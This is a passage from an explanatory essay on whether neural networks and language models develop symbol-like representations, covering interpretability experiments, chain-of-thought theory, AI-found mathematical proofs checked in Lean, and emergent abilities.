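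Changing the vectors is a stronger test. In patching, researchers run a network on two inputs and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. Suppose they think a certain vector holds the subject of a sentence. If they are right, copying that vector from a run on "birds chase dogs" into a run on "cats chase dogs" should make the network behave as though birds were doing the chasing and dogs were still being chased. In ablation, researchers switch off parts of the network and see which abilities disappear.

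### Replacing part of a network with an equation

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, went further and tried to write an equation for the vectors. They wanted to know whether ordinary networks end up using something like his tensor products, which bind fillers such as "cats" to roles such as subject. Their method is called DISCOVER, and its simplest application is to a network that reverses lists of letters:

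1. They trained the network to turn lists such as Q M Z into Z M Q. One half, the encoder, converts the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, has to produce the reversed list from that vector. Ten copies with different random starting weights all scored 100% on new lists.
2. They guessed what the fillers and roles might be. The fillers were the letters. In one guess, a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, so the M in Q M Z C was second from the left and third from the right.
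3. They set up an equation with a vector of 20 numbers for every letter and every role. It binds each letter to its role with a tensor product, adds up the results, and compresses the total of 400 numbers to 64. Gradient descent adjusted the equation until its vectors were as close as possible to the encoder's.
4. They removed the encoder, gave the equation's vectors to the original decoder, and counted how often it produced the whole reversed list correctly.

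The decoder had never trained on the equation's vectors, but it was right 99.98% of the time even in the worst of the ten copies. Counting positions only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense because a reversed list starts with the last letter. An equation that ignored order also did badly.

Tensor products strictly limit what the equation can fit, even though it has so many adjustable numbers. If roles are positions from the left, for example, then taking the vector for Q M Z, subtracting the one for Q S and adding the one for V S must give the vector for V M Z. A network's vectors don't have to obey this rule. An equation that identified each letter's role by its two neighbours was more flexible, with 729 roles instead of 21, but it fitted less well.

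McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four network designs and three tasks that depend on order. On average, the equation preserved more than 99% accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. One design, the multilayer perceptron, is the kind of network that failed Marcus's copying test, but it succeeded here after training on lists in which any letter could appear anywhere. When the researchers instead trained networks to alphabetize letters, an equation that ignored the original order worked fairly well. So these networks seem to develop a structured code for order when their task depends on it.

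### Seven language models

An LLM is harder to study because it computes a vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues started with the vectors at full stops, since an LLM has processed the whole sentence by then. They used seven open models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. For each model, they trained a separate reader to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, then gave the reader the equation's vectors instead.

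For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the readers made no errors with either kind of vector. For more complicated sentences, they were more accurate with the equation's vectors than with the real ones. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the reader reconstructed 71% of sentences perfectly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the equation's.

The researchers think that the LLM's vectors follow the tensor-product pattern imperfectly, and that the reader learns to rely on that pattern, which the equation produces more cleanly. The equation also starts from the actual sentence, so it can't lose a word as the LLM can. But the reader had trained only on the LLM's vectors, so it could not have read the equation's vectors unless the two kinds shared a format.

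These readers are still probes, so their success doesn't show that the LLM itself uses the pattern. The next experiment therefore had GPT-OSS use the equation's vectors to answer questions.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks from four areas that people have traditionally described with symbols:

| Area | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out an expression | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 |
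| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows | No polite agents are painters, and all gamblers are painters, so no gamblers are polite agents |
| Computer code | Predict a program's output | Adding Q to the front of the list S, M, V gives Q, S, M, V |
| Language | Make a sentence passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" |
| Language | Change past tense to present | "recognized" becomes "recognizes" |
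| Language | Turn a statement into a question | "The professor would visit" becomes "Would the professor visit?" |

GPT-OSS got 76% of the logic problems and 94% of the passive sentences right, and scored over 96% on each of the other tasks. The researchers then replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for the part of the input that varied, and had it generate answers. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

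This result depends on the assumption that each token's vector also contains all the earlier tokens, each in its own role. The roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called y". Equations in which each vector described only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS seems to accumulate structured information about the input as it processes each token.

However, this experiment examines how GPT-OSS stores a problem, not how it solves it. The equation adds up a separate contribution from each token, so it can't multiply −6 by 3. GPT-OSS still had to do the multiplication using the vectors it was given.

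### Moving "clever" to another noun

If a sentence's vector is a sum of bound pairs, it should be possible to edit one pair without changing the others. The edit that moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists relied on this. Similarly, replacing the equation's term for "clever, describing the object" with its term for "clever, describing the subject" should make GPT-OSS treat "The spy helped the clever poet" as "The clever spy helped the poet". The researchers also edit the vectors of later tokens, at every layer, because those tokens carry information about "clever" too.

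When the task was to change a sentence's tense, moving an adjective in this way worked 98% of the time, and moving a phrase such as "near the runner" worked 89% of the time. Moving a clause such as "who surprised the gardener" worked 96% of the time, even though GPT-OSS sometimes had to change a verb from singular to plural to match the new noun. The method also worked on arithmetic. Editing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

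Editing a word's own vector was usually enough to change which word filled a role. But editing only that vector worked much less often when the goal was to move the word to a new role. A word's identity is therefore stored mainly in its own vector, while its relationship to the rest of the sentence is spread across many tokens.

It was also possible that the edits only changed a word's position in the sentence and had nothing to do with grammar. To check, the researchers used two sentences:

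- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both, they moved "popular" from fifth place to eighth, so that it described the librarian. Each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. If only position mattered, each should have worked on both. But in some sentences with "who" clauses, the edit made for the other sentence worked up to 61% of the time, so position also has some influence.

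### Pairs the equation had never seen

Another possible explanation for these edits is that the network has a separate code for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", with nothing in common between the codes. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised this kind of scheme.

McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some letter-position pairs when they trained the equation. For instance, no training list had C in third place, though some had C elsewhere and others had different letters in third place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the equation should still give the right vector for a withheld pair. But if every pair has its own code, the equation could at best match the leftover letters to the empty places at random. With three withheld pairs, a random match would be right one time in six.

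The equation did much better than that for nearly all the networks. In trials used to tune the method, it scored between 86% and 90% on the full-stop vectors of three LLMs with five unseen pairs, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. These scores depended on a penalty that discouraged the equation from using more dimensions than it needed. Without the penalty, all three scores were 0%, but this may reflect a flaw in the equation rather than the networks, because the equation can memorise pairs separately even if the network doesn't. DISCOVER also failed, as it should, on artificial networks known to have no systematic binding.

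In tuning trials with two unseen pairs, the equation for GPT-OSS scored 94% in logic and about 100% in code and all three language tasks. It scored 43% in arithmetic, slightly worse than guessing.

The pairs were new to the equation, but the network had already had a chance to learn them. This matters because networks often fail on combinations that are new to them. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and made errors when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce systematic codes only for the combinations it includes. An older kind of word vector shows how this could happen. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen", but if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place.

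DISCOVER finds the kind of parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must have, but it doesn't show that the network can use them in every new combination. It also doesn't explain how a network builds these codes or how it then uses them.

### Turning words into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the processing inside Llama 3 70B, an open LLM from Meta. They gave it patterns like the "ga ti ga" strings that Marcus had played to infants. For example, after "cup lamp cup", "tree sock tree" and "fish door", the model should answer "fish" to complete the ABA pattern. If the examples follow an ABB pattern, such as "cup lamp lamp", it should answer "door". The researchers picked the words at random, so associations between particular words couldn't help. Llama got 95% right.

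To find out how, they examined its attention heads. Each attention layer has many heads, which work side by side. A head compares vectors to decide which tokens to draw on, then copies some information from them. Three groups of heads seemed to do most of the work:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" turn words into variables. At the second "cup", such a head looks back to the first "cup" and records where the match is, mostly leaving out the word itself. This marks the token as an A.
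2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" apply the pattern. They look at the last word of each complete example, find an A both times, and predict that an A comes next.
3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" turn the variable back into a word. They find the A in the unfinished example and copy "fish".

The last step resembles what a computer program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

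To test the first step, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cup lamp cup" and "lamp cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied the heads' output at that word from one run into the other. Llama's preference shifted from "fish" towards "door", which should not have happened if the heads represented only the word "cup". Switching off the most important heads of any one type also quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all of them to do as much damage.

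The symbolic induction heads differed from the previously known "induction heads", which find an earlier copy of a token and predict whatever followed it. The scores for the two kinds of behaviour were only weakly correlated, at 0.13.

Later tests covered 13 models from four families and added two kinds of analogy problem. The same mechanisms appeared in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but the evidence for GPT-2 was unclear. GPT-2 models did poorly on the pattern task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads, as expected if the heads are important for solving it.

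### Does the design or the data produce them?

Nobody designed these heads, but the transformer architecture may make them easy to learn. Attention can easily detect that two tokens match. It also separates what a head searches for from what it copies, much as a program separates a variable's name from its value. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested how much these properties help by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns.

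They looked for variables by trying to swap them. At the third word of the example, they subtracted the network's average vector for an A and added its average vector for a B, or the reverse. The "flip rate" is how often this made the network give the answer for the other pattern. It depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate | Most variety | Flip rate |
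|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

Networks trained on only 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. In the last row, networks trained on tokens with fixed roles still did very well on ordinary new prompts, but they could do this by learning that a certain token was usually an A. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained with a small vocabulary failed, while those trained with a large one still answered correctly.

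The network's design had much less effect. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer one at a time, including the separation between what a head searches for and what it copies. Flip rates stayed at 100% in two cases and about 90% in the third. A multilayer perceptron with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

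Design may still have mattered. The multilayer perceptron used the same learned vector for a token wherever it appeared, which gave it some built-in basis for recognising a repeated word. Marcus's copying network had separate weights for each digit, so it had no such basis. But a shared vector was enough, and it is a much weaker assumption than a rule with variables.

The results support Gwern's argument that varied data make it easier for a network to learn a rule than to memorise cases. But the effect of limited data also depended on the network's size. With only 50 different tokens, a network with 86 million parameters solved the task by a statistical shortcut, and variables appeared only after about 6.5 times as much training. A network with half a million parameters took longer to solve the task but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network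 lacked the capacity for the shortcut. If that is right, making a network bigger without more varied data could make symbols appear later.

Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three steps found in Llama, the one carried out by symbol abstraction heads. They applied the pattern differently, keeping the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of a vector and rotating them when necessary so that the right word ended up where the output layer would read it. Li and Webb think that training on more varied rules might produce the other two kinds of head, but they haven't tested this.

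Variety did have a similar effect in a second task, where the network had to remember which description went with which name. For example, given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it should answer "tall". An edit that switched the network's internal label from one pair to the other worked every time when tokens could be either names or descriptions in training, and 44% of the time when each token was always one or the other.

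### How symbolic are these networks?

A computer program treats X the same way whatever X stands for. The networks only come close to this. About a tenth of the edits to GPT-OSS failed, and the variables in Llama still contained traces of the original words. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might explain why LLMs reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same. An exact symbol system wouldn't have this weakness, though people do.

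Some of the deviations may be useful. Understanding ordinary language requires both grammatical rules and judgements of likelihood, and McCoy and colleagues think imperfect symbols might let a network combine the two. They don't know whether the deviations in GPT-OSS serve this purpose or are just noise.

A network can add correctly without using the method taught in school. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Each pathway handles numbers in a fairly regular way, but the combination isn't the carrying procedure, so a person who looked only at the model's answers and explanations would have got the mechanism wrong. A similar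 mixture might explain why DISCOVER did badly on unseen pairs in arithmetic, although nobody has shown that GPT-OSS adds in the same way.

The methods also make symbols easier to find than they might be elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly, unlike most real uses of language, and decided in advance what the roles might be. Yang and colleagues used only prompts that Llama had answered correctly when they looked for attention heads. Mechanisms found this way can also be narrow. Griffiths and colleagues mention one in a smaller model that identifies who received a drink in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but stops working after small changes to the grammar.

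The research also comes from a small group of people. Taylor Webb worked on both studies of the ABA patterns, and Webb and McCoy both co-wrote Griffiths and colleagues' paper. Smolensky invented the tensor products that DISCOVER looks for. Some other work has similar findings. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), for example, reports that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates. But it would be good if researchers who expect to find something else examined the same models.

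### Symbols as the problem, vectors as the solution

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the two sides have partly been answering different questions. They use three levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr:

- The computational level is about what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be.
- The algorithmic level is about the representations and steps the system uses.
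- The implementation level is about the physical parts that carry out those steps.

For example, we need aerodynamics to explain why wings can keep a bird in the air, and we also need an account of feathers, muscles and bones to explain how a particular bird does it.

In their view, symbols belong mainly to the computational level. Grammar defines which sentences are correct, and logic defines which conclusions follow, so they describe the problem a speaker or reasoner has to solve. Vectors and weights describe how a brain or an artificial network approximates the solution. Reasoning logically doesn't prove that someone has logical rules in their head, because a network that had learned to approximate logic very well could behave in the same way.

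This is a sensible answer to arguments based only on behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred symbols in the mind from the systematic way people think, and that inference is weaker now that networks without built-in symbols are fairly systematic too. The answer also explains why it can be useful to describe an LLM as following a rule that it sometimes breaks.

But the experiments inside networks make it hard to confine symbols to the computational level. When an edit to "clever, describing the object" changes GPT-OSS's answer as predicted, roles and fillers are part of how the network represents the sentence, and so belong to the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, saying that a better understanding of the mechanisms could provide new support for symbols at that level. McCoy and colleagues now favour limitivism, a position Smolensky proposed in 1988, which holds that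 networks approach symbol systems as an ideal limit but never quite reach it. Limitivism fits the evidence better than a strict division between symbolic problems and non-symbolic solutions.

### What is left of the original claims

As eliminativists claimed, networks can do well on tasks such as logic and grammar without built-in symbols. But contrary to what they expected, a good explanation of those networks has to include symbols, at least for the tasks studied so far. Claim (b) is therefore false in its unqualified form.

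Implementationalists can fairly say they predicted this. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also concluded that the underlying network is irrelevant to psychology, which would follow only if the network implemented the symbols exactly. Scientists still have to study the vectors to explain the edits that fail or the traces of particular words in Llama's variables.

Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires symbols has also gained a little support. Networks with quite different designs developed symbol-like codes, but the tasks were narrow, and some of the networks first found ways to succeed without such codes. Nobody has shown that every generally intelligent system would need them.

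Marcus's view that the capacity for symbols is innate has lost its strongest argument, which was that ordinary networks couldn't acquire it. He could still be right about people, who learn from far less language than LLMs do. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on child-sized amounts of data don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. Infants may need to be born with some of the capacity that LLMs can acquire from more data.

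## Do code and proof checkers make a neural system symbolic?

Networks whose internal symbols are only approximate can solve problems that take thousands of exact steps, because they can write down intermediate results and use other software. Claim (c), that the finished system uses no symbolic tools, is false of any system that runs code or a proof checker. People disagree about how much of such a system's success is due to the tools.

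### Why writing out steps helps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and generates each new token in one pass through them. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no more sequential steps. This is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the result of the one before.

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them:

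| Positions swapped | New arrangement |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

A model that writes down each new arrangement only has to read the last one and the next swap, however long the series is. There are 120 possible arrangements and ten possible swaps, so it could memorise all 1,200 cases.

A model that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It can save time by combining the swaps in pairs, all at once, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million, so a long enough series needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. For four cups or fewer, mathematicians know a method that needs the same number of rounds for a series of any length. Nobody has found one for five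 cups, and most experts believe there isn't one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much a transformer gains from written steps. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Number of written steps | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of n | 10 | Only slightly more than with no steps |
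| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Recognise every regular language |
| A power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. The cup puzzle is one example, with the 120 arrangements as the states. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some power of n, which is the usual rough definition of what a computer can solve efficiently. The last two rows assume a small change to the way the network rescales its vectors. The claim that a transformer without written steps cannot recognise regular languages also depends on unproved conjectures, such as the one about five cups.

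*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues, who showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve certain serial problems by writing out steps. Without those steps, it would need more layers as the problems grew.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a trained network will avoid mistakes. The reasoning models that failed on the Tower of Hanoi did so even though they had plenty of room to write out their steps.

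The theorems also don't show that the steps have to be symbols, only that long serial problems require more computation in sequence. Writing helps with the cups because it carries a result from the network's last layer back to its first, where the next pass can use it. A network could do the same by feeding its vectors back in without turning them into words, as "looped" transformers do.

In LLMs, however, the steps are usually words, numbers or formulas. Like Astra's notes, they don't count against claim (c), because no separate program carries them out.

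### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for secondary-school students. It has six problems, worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours. AI developers have tried both symbolic software and ordinary written reasoning on it:

| System | Year | How it wrote proofs | Result |
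|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 2024 | Formal languages | 28 of 42, silver level |
| Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 2025 | Ordinary language | 35 of 42, gold level |
| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | Ordinary language | 35 of 42, gold level |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | 2025 | Formal language | Gold level |

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. The engine applies rules of geometry to the facts in a problem until it can deduce nothing more. If it hasn't proved the goal, the language model adds a point or line, and the engine runs again. For example, the engine might fail to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. If the language model adds the midpoint of the third side, the engine can divide the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, so the two angles are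 equal.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests steps, a search program tries many combinations of them, and Lean checks the results.

AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Gemini therefore translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof eventually trained on about 80 million formal problems through reinforcement learning. It could also generate variants of a hard new problem and train on them before trying again.

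This design avoids Browning and LeCun's objection that a symbolic module doesn't provide the smooth gradient that training requires. Reinforcement learning needs only a signal of whether Lean accepted the proof, so there is no need to calculate a gradient through Lean.

The two systems solved four of the six problems in 2024 and finished one point below the gold threshold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, as only five contestants did, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. They also had advantages over the students. People translated the problems into formal languages for them, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, though AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds.

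A year later, the models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Both models solved five problems and missed the sixth. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the IMO's own graders marked Google DeepMind's. Both models differed from earlier language models in more than size. Google DeepMind, for example, had given its model extra reinforcement learning on mathematical proofs, a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems.

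The formal approach also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, which combines a search for Lean proofs with reasoning in ordinary language. It also reports that on the 2025 Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate exam, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in Lean, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

By the end of 2025, systems that wrote proofs in Lean were not clearly better or worse at contest mathematics than systems that wrote them in ordinary language. Working in ordinary language avoids having to translate the problem, but someone has to check the proof. Lean can check a proof automatically, but the result applies to the original problem only if the formal version means the same thing.

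### Where the 2026 proofs came from

Contest problems have known solutions and are short enough for a student to solve in an afternoon. In 2026, AI systems also solved famous open problems, and most of these results have proofs in Lean. Where the record is clear, Lean usually confirmed an argument that a model had already found.

#### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, the number of pairs can be at least n^(1+δ), where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

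Erdős's best arrangement was a kind of square grid, which corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that allow many more unit distances. Number theorists knew those systems well, but few people had expected them to matter for this problem.

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given a separate system for searching through proof strategies. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians (2026) report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation. The nine mathematicians worked through the argument and published a simpler version.

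The model found this result by reasoning without a proof checker, and Lean only confirmed it later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version with 14,831 lines and a separate one, from a system called Aleph Prover, with about 33,000. Both take two older theorems as given. The one uncertainty is whether the model ran any code along the way, because, as Smithsonian Magazine notes, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of its reasoning instead of the original output.

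#### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first one. A map can't be undone if it gives two different inputs the same output.

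In July 2026, mathematicians using Anthropic's Claude Fable found a map in three variables whose determinant is always −2, but which sends three different inputs to (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement. These checks added little to anyone's confidence, because a person can check the counterexample with a short calculation.

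Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, which is many more conditions than one would expect a polynomial of this size to satisfy. He therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. That makes some mathematical insight more likely, but Fable could still have used code, such as algebra software, to test its ideas, and Tao doesn't say whether it did.

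#### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. OpenAI's models proved in October that the exponent can be as low as 9/4, and in November that it can't be any lower. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several mathematicians have since proved the October result in their own ways. A Lean proof of the November result covers algorithms that don't use division.

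Maier describes the argument and the checks, but not how the model found the proof. The result is one of many that OpenAI began releasing that autumn. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI included Lean proofs for many of the results and said it would add more as it obtained them. This suggests that the arguments generally came before the Lean proofs, although it doesn't settle how the model found this one.

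Two other releases show the same order more clearly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for ten results in August, people and the model wrote up the arguments and the model then put them into Lean. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to formalise and verify it.

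Confirming proofs still matters a great deal. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers because they contained a sign error. The papers had no Lean proofs, and Lean would not have accepted a proof with that error.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

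*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a claimed proof that has no accompanying paper and consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version ran past 250,000 pages, so Alpöge didn't publish it, and he says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. Within two days, Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels had accepted the proof.

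Nobody could have confirmed this result just by reading it, so mathematicians needed the checker to know that Alpöge and Claude had a proof. The checker may also have helped find the proof. Claude would have had great difficulty making 819,000 statements fit together without running Lean as it went, but Alpöge's published account, as Maier describes it, doesn't establish how much the search relied on Lean.

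#### Search that uses Lean throughout

Some systems rely on Lean to find proofs. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) describes agents that solved open problems posed by Erdős. The simplest agent alternates between writing a proof with an LLM and checking it with Lean. It could reproduce the successes on Erdős's problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones. Lean is part of the search here because it rejects a bad attempt before the model builds on it.

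### Hybrid systems or networks that use tools?

A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to an explicit symbolic component. By that definition, an LLM with a Python interpreter or the proof checker Lean is neurosymbolic, and so are many of the best AI systems. Defenders of hybrids can add that they recommended this design. Networks are good at suggesting ideas but make mistakes, while symbolic software is exact but poor at choosing what to try. AlphaProof, for example, needs both a neural network and Lean.

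Supporters of scaling can reply that people use symbolic tools too. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't give a mathematician a symbolic module in the brain. An LLM also writes Lean the same way it writes English, one token at a time, having learned both from data. On this view, the network supplies the general intelligence, and tool use is one of its learned skills.

The comparison with people works only if the network can do a lot without the tool. Mathematicians proved difficult theorems for centuries before they had computers, so nobody thinks their ability to reason comes from Lean. If an LLM could do almost nothing without its interpreter, it would be more reasonable to say the interpreter does the reasoning.

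It also matters whether the designers or the model introduced the symbolic part. A geometry engine that designers build into a system is evidence for the neurosymbolic approach to engineering. In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, however, Astra used a general coding tool to write its own maze solver. Its designers had supplied a programming language but no method for solving mazes.

### Taking the tool away

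These two considerations suggest removing the tool to see what the system loses, and asking whether the designers or the model chose the symbolic part.

The original AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, is neurosymbolic both because its designers chose its symbolic engine and because its language model, which only suggests points and lines, can't prove anything alone. The engine is also much weaker alone. On 30 past Olympiad problems, it solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for choosing extra points, while the full system solved 25.

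AlphaProof's designers also chose its symbolic part, Lean, without which its millions of practice proofs could not have been checked. However, Lean contributes less to AlphaProof than the geometry engine does to AlphaGeometry. Lean determines whether a step is valid but not which step to try, much as the rules of Go determine who has won but do not provide a strategy. Sutton counted self-play in Go as a success for search and learning, even though the programs had the rules built in. A supporter of scaling could make the same argument about AlphaProof.

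OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model used no tools and scored seven points more than Google DeepMind's formal systems had the year before. This is good evidence that a network can do mathematics at this level without the help of symbolic software. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the model was newer and the problems were different. A proper test would give the same model the same problems with and without symbolic tools.

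Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, with and without code, are closer to that, but they don't isolate the effect of the code because the setups also handled memory differently. On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, GPT-4.1 mini's million correct moves were an achievement of the whole system, because researchers supplied both the procedure and the software that caught the model's errors.

The test has to distinguish finding a result from verifying it. Without Lean, OpenAI would still have had its disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and mathematicians could still have checked it, whereas Alpöge would have had 250,000 pages that nobody could trust. A model may also do badly without a tool only because it was always trained with one. If it had been trained without the tool, it might have learned to manage.

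A model that writes a proof without any tools may still have learned to reason partly through feedback from symbolic software. Developers often train reasoning models on questions whose answers a program can check. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model partly with programs that compared its mathematical answers with the correct ones and ran its code on test cases.

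Exact checking is a point in favour of the neurosymbolic side, because it gives training a reliable signal that human graders couldn't provide on the same scale. But a program that marks an answer right or wrong doesn't contain a method for finding the answer. R1 had to learn its methods from text and from its own attempts, so its training is evidence that symbolic software can be useful for checking answers, but not that designers have to build symbols into the network.

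## Do abilities emerge by chance, and again on a rerun?

As language models grew, some of their skills, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly. AI researchers use the term "emergence" for the appearance of an ability that nobody programmed in and that smaller or less trained models lack. They disagree about whether the suddenness is real. Recent experiments have also found that running the same training process twice can produce one network with an ability and another without it.

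### Did abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

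The same thing happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion did far better. Some techniques also worked only on large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning didn't beat ordinary prompting until the model had around 100 billion parameters.

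In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at every size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training task might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture, so the earlier failure had been a matter of scale.

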